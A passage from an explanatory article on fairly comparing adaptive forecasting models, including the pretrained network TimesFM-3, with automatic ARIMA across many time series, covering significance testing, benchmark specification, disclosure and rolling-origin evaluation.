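# Comparing an adaptive forecasting model with ARIMA across many time series

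## What is being compared, and what a real gain would be

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity, such as next month's sales or a hospital's January admissions, from its past values. Organisations seldom have just one series to forecast. A retailer may have thousands, and will usually want a single method that does tolerably well on all of them. Since the 1970s, a standard choice has been ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a family of equations that projects a series from its past values and past forecast errors. Forecasters also use ARIMA as a simple benchmark that more elaborate methods ought to beat. These include adaptive models, which adjust their parameters, weights or effective memory as new observations arrive, or infer the pattern afresh from each series' recent history.

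If an adaptive model has a lower average error than ARIMA on several hundred series, the advantage may come from the model, in which case it should return on other series and in later months, or it may be an accident of these series and dates. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares an automatic version of ARIMA with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on a huge collection of series and released in August 2026. Errors are expressed as multiples of the average error, within each series' known history, of repeating the value from twelve months before. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, a public forecasting competition, the network had the lower mean error, 0.914 against 0.923. On 101 US macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026, ARIMA had the lower error, 0.540 against 0.607. Neither difference was statistically significant, but an analyst with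 only one of the two collections might still have drawn a rule from it that the other would contradict.

### How ARIMA makes a forecast

Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, traces ARIMA to filters that electrical engineers developed in the 1930s and 1940s. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins later worked out a systematic way to apply it to business and economic data.

The "integrated" part comes first in practice. If a series has no fixed level to which it returns, the forecaster replaces each value by its change since the previous period and models the changes instead. This is differencing. Autoregression means that the forecast depends on the latest values of the series, after any differencing. The moving-average part, despite its name, does not average past values. It adds a fraction of the latest forecast errors, so that a surprise last month still affects the forecast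 for this month. A constant completes the equation, and after one round of differencing it produces drift, a steady average change per period:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t$$

Here $y'_t$ is the value at time $t$ after $d$ rounds of differencing, and $e_t$ is the error of the forecast for time $t$. The forecaster estimates $c$, the $\phi$s and the $\theta$s from the data. A label such as ARIMA(1,1,1) gives the number of autoregressive terms $p$, differences $d$ and moving-average terms $q$. Software can choose these three numbers automatically. Nau writes the $\theta$ terms with minus signs, so a $\theta$ of 0.3 in the equation above would be −0.3 in Nau's notation.

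Take an ARIMA(1,1,1) model of monthly sales with $c = 1$, $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.3$. Sales were 120 in the month before last and 126 last month, and the model had forecast 124 for last month. The latest change is then 126 − 120 = 6, and the latest error is 126 − 124 = 2. Next month's error is unknown, and the best guess for it is zero. The forecast change is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.6$$

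and adding it back to the last value gives a sales forecast of 126 + 4.6 = 130.6.

That forecast's horizon, the number of steps it reaches beyond the last known value, is one. At longer horizons, we use the previous forecast change in place of an observed one and still set the unknown errors to zero. The next change is 1 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.3 and the one after it is 2.65, so the sales forecasts are 133.9 and then 136.55. The changes approach 2, so the forecasts approach a line that rises by 2 a month.

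People often describe ARIMA as trend extrapolation, and for this model the description fits. It fails for others. Suppose the forecaster does not difference, keeps $\phi_1 = 0.5$, drops the moving-average term, and estimates a mean of 100. From the same last value of 126 the forecasts run 113, 106.5, 103.25, back towards the mean. What happens in the long run depends on the constant and on the number of differences, as R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* sets out:

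| Differences | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forecasts go to zero | Forecasts go to the mean of the data |
| One | Forecasts level off at a value that depends on the last few observations | Forecasts follow a line whose slope is the average past change |
| Two | Forecasts follow a line whose level and slope depend on the last few observations | Forecasts follow a quadratic curve |

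A widely used ARIMA function in the statistical language R does not allow a constant when a series is differenced twice, because the constant would produce a quadratic trend, which is dangerous in forecasting.

Some familiar simple methods are ARIMA models. A model with one difference and no other terms is the random walk, whose forecast is the last observed value. Adding one moving-average term gives simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink geometrically with age. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, point out that every linear form of exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA, while the non-linear forms have no ARIMA counterpart. Seasonal ARIMA models handle a yearly pattern by adding terms that reach back a full year. A cruder alternative is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from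 the same month of the previous year.

### Degrees of adaptivity

Any ARIMA forecast responds to new data, because the latest values and errors enter the equation. Adaptivity in the stricter sense concerns whether the coefficients also change, and how fast.

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) compared models that adapt to new data to different degrees, using 76 monthly US series. The models were autoregressions with six lags, mostly on differenced data, which makes them similar to ARIMA models. The least adaptive version kept the parameters estimated on data to the end of 1978 for every forecast up to 1993. A recursive version re-estimated the coefficients at each forecast origin, the last date whose data a model may use when it makes a forecast. It kept all earlier data in the sample, so each new month counted for less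 as the sample grew. A rolling version dropped the oldest data as new data arrived, with windows of 120 and 240 months.

Their most adaptive models had drifting parameters. Each coefficient follows a random walk,

$$\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + v_t$$

and a recursive procedure, the Kalman filter, revises the coefficients after every forecast error. How strongly it revises them depends on a ratio that the modeller sets, the variance of the shocks $v_t$ relative to the variance of the forecast errors. Stock and Watson used four values between 0.005 and 0.03.

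Among the versions that used only a series' own past, only the recursive model and the one with the slowest drift beat the fixed-parameter model in more than half of the comparisons. The recursive model beat the slow-drift model in 63% of cases. Fast drift seldom helped, even though formal tests had found widespread instability in these series, which should have favoured the more adaptive models. This is probably because coefficients that can change quickly also respond to noise. Some adaptivity did protect against bad failures. Compared with the recursive model, the fixed model had a mean squared error 4% lower on its best series and 16% higher on its worst.

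Re-estimating ARIMA at every forecast origin is the recursive scheme, so the benchmark is already mildly adaptive. Beating it shows the value of the adaptive model's additional flexibility, whereas beating an ARIMA model with frozen coefficients may show only that re-estimation helps.

A model can also adapt by changing how quickly it discounts old data. *Adaptive forecasting*, by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, describes a forecaster that takes a weighted average of past observations, with weights proportional to $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on from the newest observation backwards. With $\rho = 1$ every observation counts equally, and with $\rho = 0.5$ the newest has about half of the total weight and the one before it about a quarter. Standard exponential-smoothing software typically tunes this parameter on the full history, but Dalla and colleagues choose it again at each date, using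 the value that would have given the lowest mean squared error over a recent window, 50 periods by default. After a sudden shift in level, a small $\rho$ does best over that window, so the forecaster starts to discount the old data.

Pretrained networks are harder to place on this scale. ARIMA and exponential smoothing must be fitted to each series, and most earlier neural networks to each dataset. A pretrained model, as *$t_0$* (2026) explains, can forecast series from datasets it has never seen. TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters, and none of them changed between series in Ebrahim and colleagues' study. In that sense it is as rigid as an autoregression that keeps its coefficients from 1978. It counts as adaptive because it takes a series' history as input and infers a pattern from it each time.

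### What it means to detect a gain

Suppose that sales in the worked example turn out to be 129, and that an adaptive model had forecast 128. ARIMA's forecast of 130.6 missed by 1.6 and the adaptive one by 1. A loss is the penalty that the analyst attaches to a miss. If it is the absolute error, the losses are 1.6 and 1; if it is the squared error, they are 2.56 and 1. The loss differential is ARIMA's loss minus the adaptive model's loss on the same forecast. For series $i$ and date $t$,

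$$\delta_{i,t} = L(e^{\text{ARIMA}}_{i,t}) - L(e^{\text{adaptive}}_{i,t})$$

which here is 0.6 in absolute and 1.56 in squared terms. Positive values favour the adaptive model.

A single loss differential is mostly luck, so we define the true gain as the value the average differential would approach if the test continued indefinitely under the same conditions. The null hypothesis is that the true gain is zero. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops tests of this hypothesis for the kind of data considered here, the loss differentials of many series over many periods.

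A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. With a p-value of 0.03, two equally good models would produce such a gap, in one direction or the other, in about three tests out of a hundred. This does not mean there is a 3% probability that the models are equally good. Analysts call a difference significant when its p-value falls below an error rate they chose beforehand, usually 0.05.

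A confidence interval gives a range of true gains that are compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true gain in 95% of repeated studies. An estimated gain of 4% is good evidence of a positive gain if the interval runs from 1% to 7%, but not if it runs from −3% to 11%, because that range includes losses as well as gains.

Power is the probability that a true gain of a given size will be statistically significant in a test. It rises with the size of the gain and the amount of independent data, and falls as the differentials vary more. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared the models on simulated data, with 200 series in each of 36 settings. In the median setting, the standard error of the difference between TimesFM-3 and ARIMA (its typical sampling error) was about 2% of ARIMA's error, and they estimated that differences below about 6% would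 probably go undetected. Such a test would usually miss a gain of 3%, which might matter a good deal to a retailer.

### Three questions, and how far the answers reach

We can ask whether the adaptive model beats ARIMA on average, on most series, or on a particular series. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ. The average gain matters to someone whose costs add up over all the series, the share of wins to someone who wants to know what to expect on a typical series, and the single result to someone who has to forecast that series.

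A model can have a lower average error than its rival and still be less accurate on most series. This happened when Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with the rule of repeating the last observed value, using simulated series of intermittent demand in which about 70% of the values are zero. A test of the mean difference favoured TimesFM-3 at every series length, with p-values below 0.0001, yet TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate on 64.5% to 72% of the series. The last value is usually zero, which is a good guess for a series made up mostly of zeros. When the last value is an order, the rule repeats that order for twelve months, and the resulting large errors raise its average error above that of TimesFM-3.

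A forecasting model can be significantly more accurate on average without being significantly better for most individual series. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) compares house price forecasts for 362 US metropolitan areas, using models estimated separately for each area and several that also draw on data from other areas. A pooled model and two closely related models were significantly more accurate on average. In separate tests for each area, however, they were significantly better in only 57 to 62 areas, about one in six, and significantly worse in very few. The tests found no significant difference in most areas, so a city planner could not use the average result to tell which model was better for a particular city.

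It is also hard to predict which series will benefit. Stock and Watson repeated their comparison 75 times, each time adding a different one of the other 75 series as a predictor. The fixed-parameter autoregression was the best model in 88% of these comparisons for the exchange rate, while an adaptive model was best in 97% for real personal income. Ebrahim and colleagues tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage on each M4 series from the ten simulated series most like it in trend, seasonality and similar features. The correlation between predicted and actual advantage was 0.06, and the prediction did no better than a constant.

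Each of the three questions also needs a scope. If the analyst cares only about these series over these past dates, the average errors are known and there is nothing to test. The uncertainty is about whether the gain will persist on the same series next year, hold for other series, or both. These claims need different evidence because the first involves new dates and the second involves new series. Ebrahim and colleagues drew their 1,000 M4 series at random from the 32,581 monthly series with at least 120 observations for fitting, so their sample supports conclusions about long monthly series of that kind. It provides less evidence about short series and very little about other years.

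The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of series. When Ebrahim and colleagues limited the macroeconomic test to November 2025 onward, ARIMA's lead grew, to 0.722 against 0.857. Stock and Watson deliberately began their test period just before the turbulence of the early 1980s, and they warned that their numerical results depend on that choice. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* reports a significant overall difference between the International Monetary Fund's forecasts and a random walk, with the strongest evidence from the years before the financial crisis. A real gain, one that would justify changing methods, is therefore a positive expected loss differential over a stated population of series and dates, including future dates.

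### An example with 20 series

A company forecasts the monthly sales of 20 products. (The case is invented.) For each product an analyst runs ARIMA and an adaptive model from the same forecast origins, averages each model's errors, and divides the adaptive model's average by ARIMA's. The result is the relative error, and values below 1 favour the adaptive model. From the smallest to the largest, the 20 relative errors are:

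0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.01, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.03, 1.04, 1.05, 1.06, 1.08

The adaptive model's average error was 30% of ARIMA's on the first product in the list and 8% larger than ARIMA's on the last. The company has to decide whether to replace ARIMA for all 20 products, some or none, and what to use for the products it will add next year. Do these numbers show that the adaptive model forecasts better than ARIMA?

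## Setting up both models on equal terms

Each relative error in the 20-product example has ARIMA's average error in the denominator, so an analyst could lower all 20 by running ARIMA badly, without improving the adaptive model. People seldom do this on purpose, but with hundreds of series, nobody chooses each ARIMA model by hand. In practice, the benchmark is software with default settings, and those settings can matter as much as the ARIMA equation.

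### How automatic ARIMA selection works

The usual ARIMA software follows an algorithm that Hyndman and Khandakar published in 2008. It first determines how many times to difference the series, then selects the number of autoregressive and moving-average terms.

A series has a unit root if the effect of a shock never fades, as in a random walk. Differencing removes the unit root. Most tests take its presence as the null hypothesis, which biases the choice towards more differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar wanted as few differences as possible, because unnecessary ones harm the forecasts, so they chose the KPSS test (the letters are its four inventors' initials), whose null hypothesis is that there is no unit root. Its statistic is

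$$\eta = \frac{1}{T^2 \hat\sigma^2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ deviations from the mean, $T$ is the number of observations and $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the variance. When a series drifts, deviations of the same sign come one after another and the sums grow large. Take the six values from 101 to 106. In rising order they give a statistic of 0.62, and in the order 106, 101, 105, 102, 104, 103 they give 0.08. (Software also adjusts the variance for autocorrelation, which this small example leaves out.) The 5% critical value for long series is 0.463. If the statistic exceeds it, the algorithm differences the series and repeats the test, and it stops at the first non-significant result.

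For seasonal data, a separate test first determines whether to apply seasonal differencing, which subtracts from each value the value for the same season a year earlier. The 2008 algorithm uses an extended version of the Canova–Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. If the pattern is stable, ordinary seasonal terms can represent it without differencing.

The next step is to choose the orders. By default, $p$ and $q$ can each go up to 5 and their seasonal counterparts $P$ and $Q$ up to 2, which makes 324 combinations, or 648 with and without a constant. The algorithm avoids fitting them all by searching stepwise. For a non-seasonal series it starts with four models:

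- two autoregressive and two moving-average terms
- no terms of either kind
- one autoregressive term
- one moving-average term

It keeps the best of these and tries its neighbours, changing $p$, $q$ or both by one, or adding or dropping the constant. Whenever a neighbour is better, the search continues from there, and it stops when none is. The result may not be the best of all 648 models.

"Better" cannot just mean a closer fit to past data, because extra terms nearly always improve that. The 2008 article uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. R's current default, as the textbook page *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R* describes it, is the corrected version, AICc, whose penalty is heavier on short series:

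$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, $K$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance, and $n$ is the number of values left after differencing. The algorithm chooses the model with the lowest AICc. In one of Hyndman and Khandakar's examples, a series of 55 annual figures for US electricity generation, it chose ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift. The log-likelihood is −283.34, $K$ is 6 and $n$ is 54, so the AICc is 566.68 + 12 + 84/47, or about 580.5. The last term, the correction, adds only 1.8 here. With 12 values left after differencing, it would add 84/5 = 16.8, strongly favouring a smaller model.

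The algorithm cannot also use the AICc to choose the number of differences, because likelihoods are not comparable between models fitted to data differenced a different number of times. It therefore needs the unit-root tests to choose that number.

This selection produces a model for one forecast origin. A rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from successive origins, each time using only the data available by then. The fair procedure is to rerun the whole selection at each origin. If that takes too long, the analyst can keep the same orders for several origins and re-estimate only the coefficients.

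### How a benchmark ends up too weak

R can also apply a previously fitted model to new data. This is quick, but it freezes the coefficients. Suppose the monthly sales in the earlier example, where the ARIMA(1,1,1) model's forecast growth approaches 2 units a month, stop growing and stay flat for two years. The frozen model's error settles at −0.77 a month, and its forecast for a year ahead is about 21.5 units above the current level. Re-estimation would have pulled the constant towards zero. An adaptive model would have a large advantage here just from adjusting to the two years of flat sales.

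Seasonality causes larger failures. If the user doesn't specify that the data are monthly, the software may treat them as non-seasonal and leave yearly patterns out of its search. Even with the right period, it may not fit one. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated monthly series from a seasonal ARIMA process and gave automatic ARIMA 24 observations, or two yearly cycles, and the true period of 12. It did not choose a seasonal model for any series. Its mean error was 2.28, about 2.2 times that of the best method, the seasonal naive forecast. R's own version failed in the same way.

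TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.32 on these series, which is 42% below ARIMA's but about 28% above the error of repeating last year's values. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA recovered the seasonal pattern, and its error was 21–24% below that of TimesFM-3. The 42% gain therefore came from comparing TimesFM-3 with an ARIMA that had no seasonal part. *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2024) documents the R package fable, which fits a non-seasonal model and warns the user when a series has fewer than two full seasons, but such a warning is easy to miss in a run over several thousand series.

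A benchmark can also fail because of a software fault. On 96 observations from the same seasonal process, the automatic exponential smoothing in StatsForecast, a Python library, had a mean error of 2.41, while R's version had 1.04. Ebrahim and colleagues traced the gap to StatsForecast's optimiser, which had set the seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, so the model's seasonal pattern hardly changed over time. R's value was high. TimesFM-3's error was 1.12, which is 53% lower than the faulty version's (a relative error of 0.47) but 8% higher than R's (1.08).

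A missing transformation is easy to overlook because ARIMA still runs without it. ARIMA assumes that random variation stays the same size over time. If December sales are always 20% above average, the December peak is 20 units when average sales are 100 and 60 units when they are 300, and a model of the raw data has to fit both. Taking logarithms turns the 20% into a constant step. Hyndman and Khandakar logged one of their four example series, monthly visitors to Australia, and left the others untransformed. TimesFM-3 automatically rescales every input and removes the trend from strongly trending ones. Comparing it with ARIMA on raw data may therefore partly measure the benefit of preprocessing.

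Tuning can favour the adaptive model in a less visible way. Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions of a network on the test data and reports only the best, compared with a single default ARIMA. If no version is truly better than ARIMA, and the measured gains are independent with a standard error of 2% each, the best will show a gain of about 3.7% on average. Real versions of one network resemble each other, so the bias will usually be smaller, but it will still favour the network. Choosing both models' settings using only data from before the test period avoids this bias. Equal tuning means giving ARIMA's seasonal period, transformation and order limits the same attention as the network's settings, though not necessarily the same computing time, since ARIMA has fewer settings to explore.

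Some fits fail. The 2008 algorithm rejects any model that is too close to instability or for which the numerical optimisation returns an error. It can always fall back on the model without autoregressive or moving-average terms, so on a difficult series the result labelled "ARIMA" may be a plain random walk. Other systems substitute a different method. In *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues replace the score of a model that crashes or runs out of time with that of the seasonal naive forecast, and they disclose this rule.

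If the software replaces a failed ARIMA fit with another forecast and the report doesn't disclose it, the adaptive model can look better against ARIMA than it is. Suppose the adaptive model has an average error of 48 on a product, a sound ARIMA fit would have had 50, and the seasonal naive forecast has 80. The relative error should be 0.96, but it becomes 0.60 if the seasonal naive forecast replaces a failed ARIMA fit. Dropping the series can also bias the comparison, because fits tend to fail on unusual series, where the models may differ most. It is better to count the failures and show the results with and without them. Among the 20 products, the first ARIMA fits to inspect are those behind the relative errors of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55, since a faulty ARIMA fit could produce ratios this low.

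### Information that only one model has

A comparison can unfairly favor ARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues gave all the classical methods the true seasonal period but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw numbers. They defend this as ordinary practice, because an analyst usually knows whether data are monthly. Still, part of ARIMA's performance then comes from information that TimesFM-3 had to infer.

They checked how much this mattered. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year raised its error in seven of eight seasonal settings, so the missing calendar, at least in this form, does not explain ARIMA's lead on long seasonal series. They also withheld the period from the classical methods, which then had to test for seasonality. In this version of the simulation, ARIMA's worst error fell from 2.12 to 1.58 times that of the best method, but only because the best method's error rose. ARIMA's own error in that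 setting did not change. The setting had only 24 observations, too few to run the seasonality test, so the seasonal naive forecast also lost its period and its error rose from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3 then became the best method there, with an error of 1.45.

A simulation can give ARIMA even more help by supplying the true orders, so that only the coefficients have to be estimated. With this help, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 settings where the data came from an ARIMA process. On the shortest non-seasonal series, choosing the orders automatically raised ARIMA's error by 10–14%. Nobody knows the true orders of a real sales series, so a fair benchmark has to include this added error in ARIMA's results.

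In business forecasting, the extra information more often goes to the adaptive model. It may receive prices, promotions or holidays, while ARIMA sees only past sales. Forecasters call such additional variables covariates, and 46 of the 100 tasks in Shchur and colleagues' benchmark include them. ARIMA can use them too, through a regression whose errors follow an ARIMA process:

$$y_t = c + \beta' x_t + z_t$$

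Here $x_t$ contains the covariates, $\beta$ contains their effects, and $z_t$ is the ARIMA part. If only the adaptive model is given information about next month's promotion, the comparison measures the combined value of the model and the promotion calendar. Either both models or neither should have the calendar, and any future values in it must have been known at the forecast origin.

Access to data from other series is harder to equalize. A network trained on all 20 products can transfer what it learns from one product to another, while a separate ARIMA for each product cannot. This is a legitimate advantage, and a company that wants the best forecasts has no reason to remove it, but it means the network's gain over ARIMA may not come from adaptivity. The house price forecasts for US metropolitan areas improved on average when a fairly simple model pooled data from all areas. Running a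 pooled model with fixed coefficients alongside the adaptive one would help separate the effect of pooling from that of adaptivity.

### What 215 economic series say about specification

Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (1998) is the most informative early test of how much the benchmark's specification matters. It compares recursive forecasts from 49 methods, and from several ways of combining them, at three horizons on 215 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 1996. The four classes of method are autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks, and smooth transition autoregressions, whose coefficients move gradually between two sets of values as conditions change.

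The best single method overall was an autoregression with a unit-root pretest to determine whether to difference the series before fitting the model. The pretest is close to the first step of automatic ARIMA. Combining the autoregression's forecasts with those of other methods improved them further.

A chapter in *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* applies similar methods to five US series and reports results for each. The forecasts are six months ahead, from 1971 to 1996, with all models re-estimated before each forecast. The table shows the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) divided by that of an autoregression with four lags and no differencing.

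| Method | Unemployment | Inflation | Interest rate | Industrial production | Inventories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, four lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoregression, lags chosen from the data, unit-root pretest | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 1.11 | 2.55 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1.07 | 1.76 | 9.72 | 1.05 | 1.54 |
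| Neural network, two hidden layers | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Smooth transition model, differenced data | 1.04 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

On inflation, the smooth transition model is 11% better than the autoregression with four lags, so anyone who used that autoregression as the benchmark would report a gain for the nonlinear model. Against the autoregression with the pretest, the same forecasts are 6% worse (0.89/0.84 = 1.06). The pretest made the forecasts worse for unemployment and the interest rate, and it lowered the error by only 1% on average over the five series. But an analyst who omits it cannot know beforehand which series will have worse forecasts as a result.

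Specification matters just as much for the flexible models. On the interest rate, one neural network had nearly ten times the benchmark's error, while another with an additional layer was slightly better than the benchmark. A poor choice of network could make ARIMA look unbeatable. *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions and neural networks* re-examines the question using 47 monthly series from the G7 economies. For each type of model, it uses a single specification that can change over time, whereas earlier studies had mostly used several fixed ones. The smooth transition model generally beat the linear autoregression, and it also beat several fixed versions of itself. Nonlinear models may therefore have done poorly in earlier comparisons partly because of how researchers set them up.

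### Why ARIMA alone may be too low a bar

Even a well-run ARIMA may not be the strongest simple method for a given collection. In the M3 forecasting competition, which had 3,003 series, exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA on the seasonal data, and ARIMA did better on the annual data. Hyndman and Khandakar mention a possible reason for the seasonal result, which is that ARIMA has many more seasonal models to choose from, and choosing among them adds uncertainty. Software can also select the form of exponential smoothing automatically, using an information criterion, so adding it to the comparison takes little work.

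The Theta method, which won the M3 competition, also takes little computation to add. The standard version removes the seasonal pattern, then averages an extrapolated straight line and a forecast from simple exponential smoothing. The seasonal naive forecast is useful as a check on ARIMA. It has no parameters to estimate, so it cannot fail to converge or select the wrong orders. If ARIMA is much less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on seasonal data, it has probably failed to model the seasonal pattern.

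A simple average of several methods is often a harder opponent than any of its members. Let $e_k$ be the error of method $k$ on one forecast, with $m$ methods in all. Then

$$\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_k\right| \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} |e_k|$$

If one method's forecast misses by +6 and another's by −2, the average of the two forecasts misses by 2, while the mean of their absolute errors is 4. The absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the mean absolute error of the forecasts in it, and it is smaller whenever some of their errors have opposite signs.

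Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the final 18 months of their 1,000 M4 series and repeated the forecasts with shortened histories. Their results show how much the size of the gain can depend on the choice of benchmark. All entries are mean errors on the same scale, and the combination is the average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
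|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |

With 48 months of history, TimesFM-3's error is 5.7% lower than ARIMA's but slightly higher than the combination's, so a company that could switch to the combination at almost no cost would gain nothing from TimesFM-3. With 24 months, TimesFM-3's error is 11% lower than ARIMA's and 4.6% lower than the combination's, so its advantage over the combination is less than half its advantage over ARIMA.

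One bad method can also spoil a combination. This happened on simulated series whose seasonal pattern drifted, where Theta used one fixed pattern for the whole history and its error reached 4.16. Over all the simulations, ARIMA did better against TimesFM-3 than the combination did. Running several benchmarks is therefore sensible, but the analyst should name the main one before seeing the test results. Choosing whichever simple method did best on the test data would give the simple methods the same advantage that the best of 20 networks had.

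### What to disclose

The term "auto-ARIMA" is too vague to identify a benchmark because implementations differ. StatsForecast limits the total number of autoregressive and moving-average terms to five by default, and fable limits it to six. Fable chooses seasonal differences based on the measured strength of the seasonal pattern, whereas the 2008 algorithm used the Canova–Hansen test. Fable also uses a faster approximation during the search when a series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12.

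The same function can also change between versions. Version 8.5 of forecast, the R package that contains automatic ARIMA, improved the stepwise search, according to the release notes of *forecast 9.0.2* on CRAN, the public archive of R packages. The release notes for fable on CRAN list fixes for bugs that could have distorted a benchmark. In one, ARIMA could store the wrong model specification after an approximate search. In another, refitting an exponential smoothing model applied the transformation twice.

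A reader who wants to judge or repeat the comparison needs the following for both models:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Software | Package, version, function and every setting that differs from the default |
| Seasonality | The period supplied for each type of series, and how many series received a seasonal ARIMA model |
| Transformation | Logarithms or other rescaling, and whether the rule was the same for all series |
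| Model selection | Tests for differencing, limits on the orders, and the selection criterion |
| Updating | How often the orders were chosen again and the coefficients re-estimated |
| Tuning | How many versions of each model the analyst tried, and on which data the analyst chose between them |
| Information | Length of history, covariates, and data from other series, including any pretraining |
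| Failures | Number of failed or timed-out fits, the series affected, the substitute forecast, and results without those series |
| Other benchmarks | Which simple methods ran next to ARIMA, and which one the analyst had named in advance as the main opponent |

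## Choosing the series and the test periods

A comparison of two well-specified models can still mislead if the test covers an unusual year or a convenient set of products. The 20 relative errors in the example depend on which months the analyst forecast and how the analyst chose the 20 products. It is safest to make both choices before seeing any errors.

### Forecasting from successive origins

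A rolling-origin evaluation imitates the way a forecaster would have used the models at the time. Suppose the company has monthly sales from January 2019 to December 2025 and plans three months ahead. With a new origin every three months, the timetable for 2025 is:

| Forecast origin | Expanding window | Rolling window of 48 months | Months forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2019 to December 2024 | January 2021 to December 2024 | January to March 2025 |
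| March 2025 | January 2019 to March 2025 | April 2021 to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
| June 2025 | January 2019 to June 2025 | July 2021 to June 2025 | July to September 2025 |
| September 2025 | January 2019 to September 2025 | October 2021 to September 2025 | October to December 2025 |

The expanding and rolling windows correspond to Stock and Watson's recursive and rolling schemes. A rolling window drops the oldest months, which helps if old sales no longer resemble current ones but otherwise wastes data. The type of window is a model setting, so ARIMA and the adaptive model may use different types. For a pretrained network, usually only the input history moves forward.

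The horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast, because the ranking of the models can change with it. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecast horizon in their simulations from 12 to 48 months. They divided each method's error by the lowest error any method had in the same setting, then took each method's highest ratio, leaving out series whose growth levels off. Over the first 12 months, the highest ratio was 1.31 for TimesFM-3 and 2.11 for ARIMA. Over months 25 to 48, it was 1.80 for TimesFM-3 and 1.41 for ARIMA.

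Using more origins takes more computing time. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to ten for datasets with 10 to 2,000 series, and only one for larger datasets. This limits computing time, but it tests the largest datasets on only one stretch of dates. For seasonal sales, the test should cover whole years, preferably more than one. The four origins in the timetable include only one December, and starting a year earlier would add another.

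Many analysts make a new forecast every month. Doing so from December 2024 to September 2025 gives ten origins and 30 forecasts per product, compared with four origins and 12 forecasts in the timetable, but the sales still come from the same 12 months. June 2025 is forecast in March, April and May, so if a warehouse strike halves June sales, all three forecasts will miss badly. The additional forecasts make the result depend less on the starting month, but the errors are correlated, so the 30 forecasts are not independent pieces of evidence.

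Ebrahim and colleagues forecast their M4 series 18 months ahead from up to three origins a year apart. Neighbouring forecasts overlapped by six months, so they averaged the errors within each series and counted each series once. The overlap is much greater in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026), which compares three pretrained networks with a seasonal ARIMA and a machine-learning baseline. Each day, the models forecast the next 96 hours of the hourly carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. One of the two tests has 14 origins, but the forecasts cover only 17 days, enough for four that do not overlap.

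### Using the figures available at the time

Late invoices and returns may change March sales figures in April, and statistical offices sometimes revise economic data years later. An analyst who downloads the whole history afterwards gives the models corrected figures that nobody had at the forecast origin. The macroeconomic test by Ebrahim and colleagues has this weakness, because its forecasts start from December 2024 but all the data come from the August 2026 edition of the database.

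Both models receive the same corrected figures, but the corrections may help the adaptive model more. A model that reacts strongly to the latest value will lose more accuracy when that value is wrong, so a test on corrected data probably understates this drawback of adaptivity.

The remedy is to keep old versions of the data. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a forecasting platform whose database stores each correction alongside the original figure, so researchers can reconstruct the data available at any past moment. A company without such an archive can start saving a copy every month. It also has to decide which version of a figure counts as the outcome, for example the one on record three months later.

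Filling gaps can also leak later data into a forecast. Nicolaysen interpolates short gaps and uses the filled series as both input and outcome. If a gap falls just before an origin, the filled values can depend on observations from after that origin.

### Which series belong in the test

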